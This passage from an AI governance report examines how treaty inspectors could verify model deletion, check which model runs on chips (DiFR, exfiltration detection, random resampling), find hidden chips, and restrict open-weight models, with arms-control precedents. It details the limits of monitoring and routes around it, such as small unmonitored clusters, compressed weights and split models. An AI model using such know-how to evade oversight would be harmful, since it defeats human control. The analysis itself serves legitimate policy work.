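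Copying is also quick, since the same 10-gigabit link could move a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes. Someone may have covertly copied a model long before any deletion order, which would be easier for its developer than for an outsider.

For these reasons, Barnett concluded in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that verifiable deletion is "an unsolved problem". He argues that a country that had deleted every copy might still be unable to convince others that it had. An honest country would then give up its model without earning its rivals' trust, and the rivals might keep their own copies as insurance.

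Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would be enough to verify that a dangerous future model had been deleted. Deletion of existing models is harder to verify, because developers trained them before any treaty inspectors were there to keep such logs. If anyone can download a model's weights, no one could credibly claim that every copy had been deleted.

### Checking which model a chip runs

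If inspectors cannot confirm that a company has deleted a model, they can still check that the company's chips run only approved models. Barnett proposes this check for catastrophically dangerous models. He also proposes that inspectors watch for weights leaving the developer's systems.

The simplest check is to give the approved model the same request and compare the answers. But the same model can produce different answers to the same request, because its words are normally selected partly at random and chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In one experiment, a model given the same input 1,000 times with the random selection switched off still produced 80 different answers.

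Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with the random choice by having the company and the verifier use the same seed, a number from which a program generates all the others it needs. For each possible next token, the model calculates a score, ℓ, and the program generates a random number, *g*. The company's system outputs the token with the highest value of

z = ℓ + T·g

where T, the temperature, controls how much the random numbers matter. The verifier runs its own copy of the approved model on the same text, calculates the same values and sees which token it would have chosen.

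For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three possible words:

| Word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | 0.38 | 2.38 |
| dog | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| bird | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The verifier expects "dog". If the company's answer has "cat", the gap is only 0.02, which rounding might explain. If it has "bird", the gap is 1.60, which suggests another model or different settings. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than machines running the declared model and settings produce. Checking an answer also takes less compute than writing one, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as efficient.

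Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model properly. Within 300 tokens, the method could also tell honest runs from runs whose weights had been compressed to four bits each, with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They scored detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

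Smaller changes took longer to detect. Detecting compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the two sides used different types of chip, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight change in the largest model's sampling temperature, though other ways of combining the gaps worked better. These experiments compared altered versions of the approved model with the original. A completely different model should be easier to detect, since its choices would usually differ more.

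A second version of the test compares the model's internal calculations instead of its words. The company sends a short summary of those calculations with each answer, and the verifier compares it with a summary of its own. This version detected four-bit compression from two tokens. However, it shows only that the approved model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so the version based on words is more useful for enforcing a list of approved models.

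Cryptography can provide stronger proof, but it is much too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights. They also cite an estimate that another system, used with a 13-billion-weight model, would need 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer.

### From a test to an inspection system

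*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) builds a wider monitoring scheme on the same idea. A trusted log records every request, answer and seed. A separate server then reruns a random sample of the requests on a trusted copy of the model, and a security team investigates any large differences.

A small random sample can catch repeated use of a forbidden model. If inspectors recheck one answer in a hundred, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 300 answers from that model. If it produced only one answer, they have a 1% chance of picking it.

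Rinberg and colleagues designed a detector to catch someone stealing weights through a company's own servers. In tests with a 30-billion-weight model, it cut the amount of information a thief could take out unnoticed to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

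The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate. Its abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. A million checks of honest output would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Inspectors could investigate 100 by hand, but they would need further automatic tests to deal with 10,000.

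The results also assume that the log is complete, that the checking server is honest, that nobody can predict which answers the server will sample, and that information leaves only through the monitored channel. A company guarding against theft can arrange much of this. Under a treaty, the company or its government might try to cheat, so inspectors would need their own equipment to record what leaves the chips.

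Engineers have begun to build such equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, run on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that combines DiFR with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Amodo is a hardware company that develops these tools, so it has an interest in their adoption. Amodo also reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

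Inspectors could also use proofs of erasure here, repeatedly wiping a chip's memory and reloading only an approved model. At 10 gigabits per second, filling the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 would take about a minute. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes and rechecking outputs strictly enough to limit hidden information to less than 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that met these thresholds, and the 0.5% that Rinberg and colleagues achieved is 50 times the 0.01% limit.

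Inspectors would also need a trusted copy of every approved model and access to customers' queries. Companies will not want to give either to a foreign government. Amodo proposes that outsiders check only a narrow set of agreed claims, while the weights and customer data stay confidential. Rinberg and colleagues would allow the checking server to be disconnected from outside networks, which would make both easier to keep secret.

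### Chips outside the monitoring

None of this would detect a copy running on chips that inspectors did not know about. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is or will soon be possible to verify how much computing capacity there is, where it is, and how much of it is used for training or inference, but these checks also require finding the chips first.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records and company documents can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands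 to millions of chips have no known owner.

Running a hidden copy would not take many chips. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model and leave some memory for running it. Scher and colleagues would allow up to sixteen H100s outside declared facilities, a limit they chose mainly with training in mind. A treaty that had to stop people from running a model that was supposed to be deleted would need a lower limit, and inspectors would have far more places to search.

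Access is another obstacle. Barnett notes that governments may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let inspectors in. A rival would have particular reason to worry about a hidden copy of the weights at such a site. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records might reveal how many chips the site had, but not which model they were running.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and records

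Employees may reveal copies of the weights that equipment cannot detect. Inspectors could ask a company's engineers where they kept backups and which outside firms had received the weights, then compare the answers with access logs and storage bills. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors alongside employees to question them and examine the hardware. Inspectors might also have AI agents search the company's data for possible violations.

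The article argues that these methods would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. They would be less reliable for finding a copy of the weights, because a large training run takes many chips and weeks of work by a team, while one person can keep a copy on a drive. Records could show that a company had made an undeclared copy, but they could not rule out unrecorded copies.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a programme with a staff than a drive in someone's safe, because more people know about the programme. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy has an independent 2% chance each year of reporting it. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within five years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only three know, it is about 26%. The 2% is only an illustration, and people who share a secret may not act independently.

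Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Five include whistleblower protection, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. These measures are mainly meant to find hidden chips, but the whistleblowers, interviewees and researchers might also know about hidden weights. Barnett wants interviews, whistleblower protection and resident inspectors in place before anyone develops a dangerous model. Starting early would also help with a later deletion order, because inspectors would already know who had handled the weights.

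### How much assurance is enough

Weights on a drive do no harm until someone uses them, so inspectors could tolerate some doubt about whether a copy existed if they could rule out the uses that worried them. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the use.

Fairly simple checks would be enough for a public service. A company could not serve millions of people from a hidden cluster, and its customers would know that the service existed. Inspectors would mainly need to check that the company was not offering an old model under a new name, and DiFR is well suited to that.

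Secret use for AI research is harder to detect, but its value depends partly on how many copies of the model can run at once. A developer with 100,000 monitored chips and sixteen hidden ones could do only a tiny fraction of its former work in secret. Monitoring could therefore remove most of the benefit of keeping the model, even without proof that the developer had deleted it.

That would not be enough to prevent a cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range cheaply, so a small group with a copy might need only a few chips to carry out an attack. No existing monitoring system could rule out that possibility. The group would also be unlikely to obey an order to delete its copy, so governments would still need to improve their defences.

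A country might also keep a copy in reserve in case the treaty collapsed. Its rivals would care about the copy even if they were certain nobody was using it. They could limit its value by controlling the chips, because to use the model at large scale the country would have to take over monitored data centres, which inspectors would notice. That would give the rivals some time to respond, though less than if the country had to train a new model first.

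A copy of a model normally becomes less valuable as better models appear. Rinberg and colleagues rely on this when they suggest that a very slow theft may not matter, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. A compute cap would slow or stop the arrival of better models, so a hidden copy would stay valuable for longer and inspectors might have to keep looking for many years.

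A deletion order could still help inspectors, even though they cannot prove that everyone has complied. If it is illegal to possess the model, finding a copy is enough to establish a breach, whereas if a company only has to withdraw it, inspectors would also have to show that someone had run it.

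## What arms treaties achieved in destroying existing stockpiles

Governments have agreed to destroy existing weapons before, and they were mostly able to prove to one another that they had destroyed the large, visible ones. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies scrapped dozens of battleships. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agent. Some weapons survived because governments hid them, won exemptions or found other uses for them.

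### Battleships scrapped by name

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the naval treaty to end a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) names every capital ship that each country could keep, whereas the later nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a cut-off date to decide which countries could keep their weapons. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". The treaty's tables list most of these ships and give the following totals for the first round of scrapping.

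| Country | Finished ships | Unfinished or planned ships |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 10 | 14 |

About two-fifths of these 76 ships were incomplete hulls or plans, and the four British ones were barely more than designs. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, historians agree that Britain formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain with.

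Scrapping had two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to make the ships unable to fight, by removing or destroying their guns, ammunition, torpedoes and radios, along with either the armour or the engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets, and it could keep only one target ship at a time. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations, but not the ban on turning a scrapped ship back into a warship.

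The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments could rely on newspapers, naval attachés and ordinary spying, because a battleship was too big to hide and took years to build.

The treaty also grandfathered some ships. It limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons but let Britain keep *Hood*, which displaced 41,200. Navies could rebuild retained ships only to protect them against air and submarine attack, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. With a few exceptions, they could not change the side armour or main guns. This resembles the freeze that Scher and colleagues propose for old AI models, except that the naval rule limited the purpose of a change as well as its size. A similar AI rule might allow further training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests but forbid training that makes it more capable. Inspectors would find that distinction harder to check than the thickness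 of a ship's deck armour.

As an exception, each country could convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, and both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty's drafters had called the carriers that existed in 1921 "experimental" and did not foresee that carriers would replace battleships as the most important warships.

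### The dispute over Mutsu

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships he wanted scrapped. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, reports that his proposal would have scrapped 846,000 tons of American ships, 583,000 tons of British ships and 449,000 tons of Japanese ships. Hughes said the United States had already spent $330 million on its unfinished ships.

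Under his plan, each of the three navies would keep one recently completed ship: *Hood* for Britain, *Maryland* for the United States and *Nagato* for Japan. Japan would scrap *Nagato*'s sister ship, *Mutsu*, which the Americans counted as unfinished. The Japanese delegates replied that *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, schoolchildren's donations had largely paid for the ship, and the delegates feared that scrapping it would badly hurt public morale.

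The talks were deadlocked by 30 November 1921. In mid-December Hughes met the chief British and Japanese delegates, Arthur Balfour and Kato Tomosaburo. Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build too. By then they had agreed on a ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese fleets, and a second ship of the latest design would give Japan a larger share of the strength than of the tonnage.

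Japan kept *Mutsu*, and the United States got to finish two more battleships and agreed to scrap two older ones. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report on the settlement, describes the two unfinished American ships as about 90% complete. Balfour asked for two ships of a much larger new design for Britain, but Hughes held him to 35,000 tons each, and Britain gave up four old ships in return. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons the following May that Britain had "no alternative" but to build if it was to preserve the agreed ratios (Hansard, 1922).

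Japan's demand to keep one ship led to five more modern battleships than Hughes had first proposed. The permitted American fleet rose from 500,650 to 525,850 tons. Britain's fell from 580,450 to 558,950, but Britain was the only one of the three largest naval powers allowed to start new battleships during what was meant to be a ten-year building holiday. The treaty also let France and Italy, which had much smaller fleets, start new ships from 1927. The United States gave up 771,000 tons, according to Arms Control Wonk, about 9% less than Hughes had offered.

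A list of exempt AI models could grow in the same way. If China insisted on adding a model it had just finished training, the United States might ask to add one too, and both might offer to delete several old models in exchange. That would shorten the list while leaving the most capable models in use.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and took four years to complete. Finke warns that AI developers who expected a cap to expire could likewise use the remaining time to prepare. Italy and Japan had also built cruisers above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. But the old battleships that had been scrapped were not rebuilt after the limits expired.

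### Missiles eliminated under inspection

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect in June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to eliminate the missiles they had. By the deadline, the United States had eliminated 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846.

Crews burned or blew up most of the ballistic missiles and cut up the cruise missiles. During the first six months, each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Before destroying a missile, the country could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system. The United States later reused warheads from its Pershing II missiles in bombs.

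The two countries first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles and launchers being destroyed, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For the first three years, each side could also make up to 20 inspections a year at short notice.

Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They could measure what left the factory and eventually X-ray it. Data centre inspectors would face a similar problem, since they would have to recognise a forbidden model inside a permitted service.

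The declarations did not cover every missile. In 1990 the public learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty. The Soviet Union said it did not have to declare them because it no longer owned them. Similarly, a company ordered to delete a model might already have given a copy to a partner in a country that had not joined an AI treaty.

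The ban broke down long after the original missiles had been destroyed. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Inspectors had verified that the old missiles were destroyed, but neither government had kept a permanent inspection system to detect new ones.

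### Chemical weapons and missed deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every country that joins. Eight members declared stockpiles. Russia held roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States roughly 28,000, together about 94% of the total. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, checked the declarations and kept inspectors at the destruction plants while they operated.

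The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids dumping the weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in the open. Countries therefore had to build special plants, which burned the agents in incinerators or broke them down with other chemicals. Much of the stockpile was inside old shells and rockets that still contained explosives, so workers or robots had to take the weapons apart first.

Members had until April 2007 to finish, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States missed even the later date. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The other members responded to the delays by asking for regular reports and site visits instead of ending the agreement.

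The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons in 1985, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and expected it to take about nine years. Technical problems, local opposition to incinerators and the search for other methods caused long delays. The cost rose from an early estimate of under $2 billion to about $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million for each tonne of agent.

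Russia could not easily pay to destroy its chemical weapons in the 1990s. The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye in western Siberia, and Germany, Britain, Canada and others also contributed. Inspectors measured the chemical agent going into the plant, so donors could check what their money was destroying. Payments for deleting AI models would be harder to justify, since the recipient could keep a copy.

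Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may keep or make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack, up to a total of one tonne per country. For the United States, that is less than 0.004% of the stockpile it destroyed. A similar allowance would not work for a model, because a single copy of the weights can be used to make any number of others. Laboratories can likewise grow smallpox virus from a tiny sample, so governments restricted who could hold it instead of limiting the amount.

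Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous at sea. The removal was remarkably fast, but OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration. In 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

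After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have links to the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared. Libya had also hidden part of its stockpile, and declared it only after Muammar Gaddafi lost power in 2011. In both countries, a change of government gave inspectors access that the convention had not secured. The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so.

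Russia may also have left something out of its declaration. Less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the end of Russia's declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. A few grams can kill many people, so a small undeclared amount could be enough for an assassination even if it would make little difference in a war.

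### Which conditions hold for model weights

Inspectors could count ships, missiles and containers of chemical agent, and each one destroyed reduced its owner's forces. If the Soviet Union had secretly kept 1% of the missiles it had to destroy under the INF Treaty, it would have had 18, too few to replace the force it had given up. A developer that secretly kept 1% of its copies of a model would still have the whole model. Governments can count models but not their copies, and a proof of erasure covers only the drive being tested.

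It also helped that shipyards and missile factories were large and few, so governments knew where to look for replacements. The same is true of large training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that checks on AI development are practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Such checks would help inspectors stop a country from training a replacement for a deleted model, but not from copying one that had escaped deletion.

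The agreements had some protection against cheating because destroyed weapons were slow to replace. Even after the naval limits expired, a new battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond. A government that had deleted every copy of a model would also need time, chips and staff to train another. That protection would weaken as algorithms improved, and a surviving copy would remove it.

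The parties must also want the agreement more than the weapons, and they often did. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the naval treaty formalised cuts that politicians in the United States, Britain and Japan already wanted. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History, 1922), an American naval view from the time, put Japan's naval spending at nearly half the national revenue. Britain had disabled 18 old ships and sold most of them before the treaty took effect. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the United States removed its missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Both countries also kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets.

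Some old AI models resemble those ageing battleships. A company might readily delete a model it has already retired and replaced with a better one, but doing so would remove little danger. The best models are closer to *Mutsu* because they are new, expensive and more capable than what rivals have. They earn money for their owners, who could not build replacements under a compute cap. A government would therefore probably prefer deletion only if it feared these models a great deal, or feared its rivals' models more.

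AI chips meet most of the conditions better than weights do. They are physical objects, a few factories make the most advanced ones, and a country without those factories would need years to replace them. The INF Treaty required each side to destroy its large missiles but let it keep the small, secret warheads. An AI agreement could similarly require owners to destroy or lock up chips but let them keep the weights, which they could then run only on the remaining chips. That would limit large-scale use for research or military planning much more than it would limit a single cyberattack.

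## Open-weight models already released

A company can end the use of a closed model by turning off its own servers. But developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, so a government that wanted to withdraw an open-weight model would have to act against the websites that host it, the companies that rent out chips and the people who run it.

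*The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might still stop a model from spreading if its developer had shared the weights with only a small group, though it would be very hard to verify that nobody had made more copies. Once a model is published, thousands of people may have copies before any government decides to act.

### The leading open models

The table lists four of the largest open models of late 2026. The figures for Mistral's model come from Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The other figures come from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* and ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

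| Model | Developer | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba (China) | 2.4 trillion |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 1.1 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1 trillion |

Other leading open models include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, all Chinese. An Amazon vice president says in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that the company released Ergo in December partly because it saw no comparable American open model from a company of its standing.

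Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token: 104 billion for Kimi and 55 billion for Ergo. The usual formula for training computation counts only these active weights. If both models were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1-405B was, pre-training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Ergo and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for Kimi. Both would then be above the cap in MIRI's draft but below a cap of 10²⁵. Ergo would be under MIRI's cap only if Amazon trained it on fewer than about 3 trillion tokens, which is unlikely for a model of that size.

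Open models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. They trail by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177.

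The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking, where open models could do some of the most harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. The gap is also wider for people with little hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

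### Running a model on sixteen chips

To run at full speed, a model needs all its weights in the chips' memory. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold the model:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

A trillion-weight model can fit on the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, so someone could run one legally without inspectors knowing. After loading the weights, sixteen H100s would have 280 gigabytes left for the working memory the model needs while it answers.

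Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the sizes of the three Ergo versions Amazon published, and Tom's Hardware gives the size of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

| Model and format | Size of weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo, 4-bit | 626 GB | 8 |
| Mistral Large 4, at 8 bits | about 1,000 GB | 13 |
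| Ergo, 8-bit | 1,170 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,560 GB | 20 |
| Ergo, 16-bit | 2,220 GB | 28 |

These are minimums. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla suggests using 64 or more chips to serve Kimi K3, and the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300s. Most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it, but a small group that wanted the model only for itself would need much less capacity than a company with customers.

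The original draft measures a cluster by its computing speed and ignores its memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s would therefore count as 16 H100-equivalents but have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold any model in the table.

MIRI has since proposed a memory limit, described in its Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, so an unmonitored cluster could have at most nine H200s. The limit is meant to prevent distributed training, in which someone hides thousands of chips at small sites and trains one model on all of them over the internet. The team estimates that it would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many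 sites.

The limit does less to stop people from running open models. It would keep Kimi K3 in its published format off unmonitored clusters, but both the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Ergo would still fit. Scher and colleagues say that governments might have to lower the limit on computing capacity to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 gigabytes, the 4-bit version of Ergo would still fit, with 14 gigabytes to spare. That leaves little working memory, but someone could compress the weights further, to about 410 gigabytes at three bits each.

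People can also keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which the proposed limit does not count. Ergo uses 55 billion weights for each token, or about 28 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A server that reads 300 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore produce at most about 11 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one person. Two groups with legal clusters could each load half of a model and pass intermediate results between them. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that the ban may be hard to enforce.

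### What governments could still control

Removing a model from websites would mainly affect people who don't already have it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and its licence lets anyone redistribute the weights. Other sites could therefore have legal copies long before an order came. File size is only a minor obstacle, since Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. But many companies would avoid a model available only from illegal sites, partly because someone might have tampered with it.

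Cloud providers are easier to regulate, because their data centres are large and a treaty would already require inspectors to monitor them. A government could order providers to refuse to run listed models. Inspectors could check compliance by testing a model's answers with a method such as DiFR, since a customer could defeat a simple file comparison by changing a few weights. Inspectors would have their own copy of any open model, so they would not need a company to reveal its secrets. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop countries outside the agreement from renting chips in member countries. None of these measures would affect someone who owned a small cluster.

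A ban on serving models at large scale would reach the companies through which many people use open models. A company as large as Fireworks, for example, could not hide its business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

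Licences could help regulators find these businesses. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Amazon restricts resale of Ergo above the same annual revenue, so both developers should know who their largest resellers are. Banning those services would end most casual use, but companies could still run a model for their own staff unless the rule also covered private use.

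The MIRI draft's limit on further training would prevent large improvements to open models but not small changes that make them more dangerous. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average but warns that the downloaded weights do not include the safeguards on its own service. Anyone who runs the model has to supply their own safeguards, which an attacker will not do.

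Moonshot tried to build a safeguard into the weights by removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre, the published version solved 81% of the problems in a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The difference is modest, and further training might undo it. The draft sets a threshold of 10²² FLOP for reporting a training run, so someone could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 16 billion tokens without reporting it. But training usually takes more memory than running a model, so this would be difficult on a cluster below the memory limit.

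Lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters is the only one of these measures aimed at private owners, and it quickly becomes impractical as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find data centres with 1,000 chips, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even a limit of eight H100s would not reliably exclude Ergo, and a rule that also counted ordinary memory would cover servers that companies use for databases and websites.

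### Encryption, DVDs and printed guns

The United States has a poor record of suppressing published files. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. At the time, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition that needed an export licence. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

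Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program, challenged the licensing rules in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence before he published it. The court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code.

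Film studios had more success in court with DeCSS, a 1999 program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. They sued *2600*, a hackers' magazine that had put the code on its website. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, an appeals court agreed in 2001 that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it or linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. DeCSS stayed easy to find despite the order, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts.

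In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published a design for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, but people had reportedly already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. In 2016 an appeals court, citing national security, refused to suspend the restrictions while the group's lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether they violated the First Amendment. The government agreed in 2018 to let the group publish, but several states sued, and a federal judge blocked the agreement because officials had not followed the proper procedure.

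These cases do not rule out an American ban on posting weights. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, so a court might treat weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. Researchers who study weights would disagree. A restriction on running a model would be easier to defend in court, since it would regulate conduct rather than publication.

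Governments also have an advantage with AI models that they lacked with DeCSS, which ran on any home computer and was short enough to print on a T-shirt. A model like Kimi K3 is far too large to print. The largest open models also need expensive chips to run well, and a treaty could require the owners of large clusters to refuse to run them. But in all three cases the files stayed in circulation whatever the courts decided, and a treaty's drafters should expect the same of a popular model.

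### If only closed models are withdrawn

A treaty that withdrew closed models but could not withdraw open ones would push users towards the open ones. Many users have already switched to open models. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, were open, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. @IT cites figures showing that Chinese models' share of use among businesses on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. These shares are probably higher than in the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and models.

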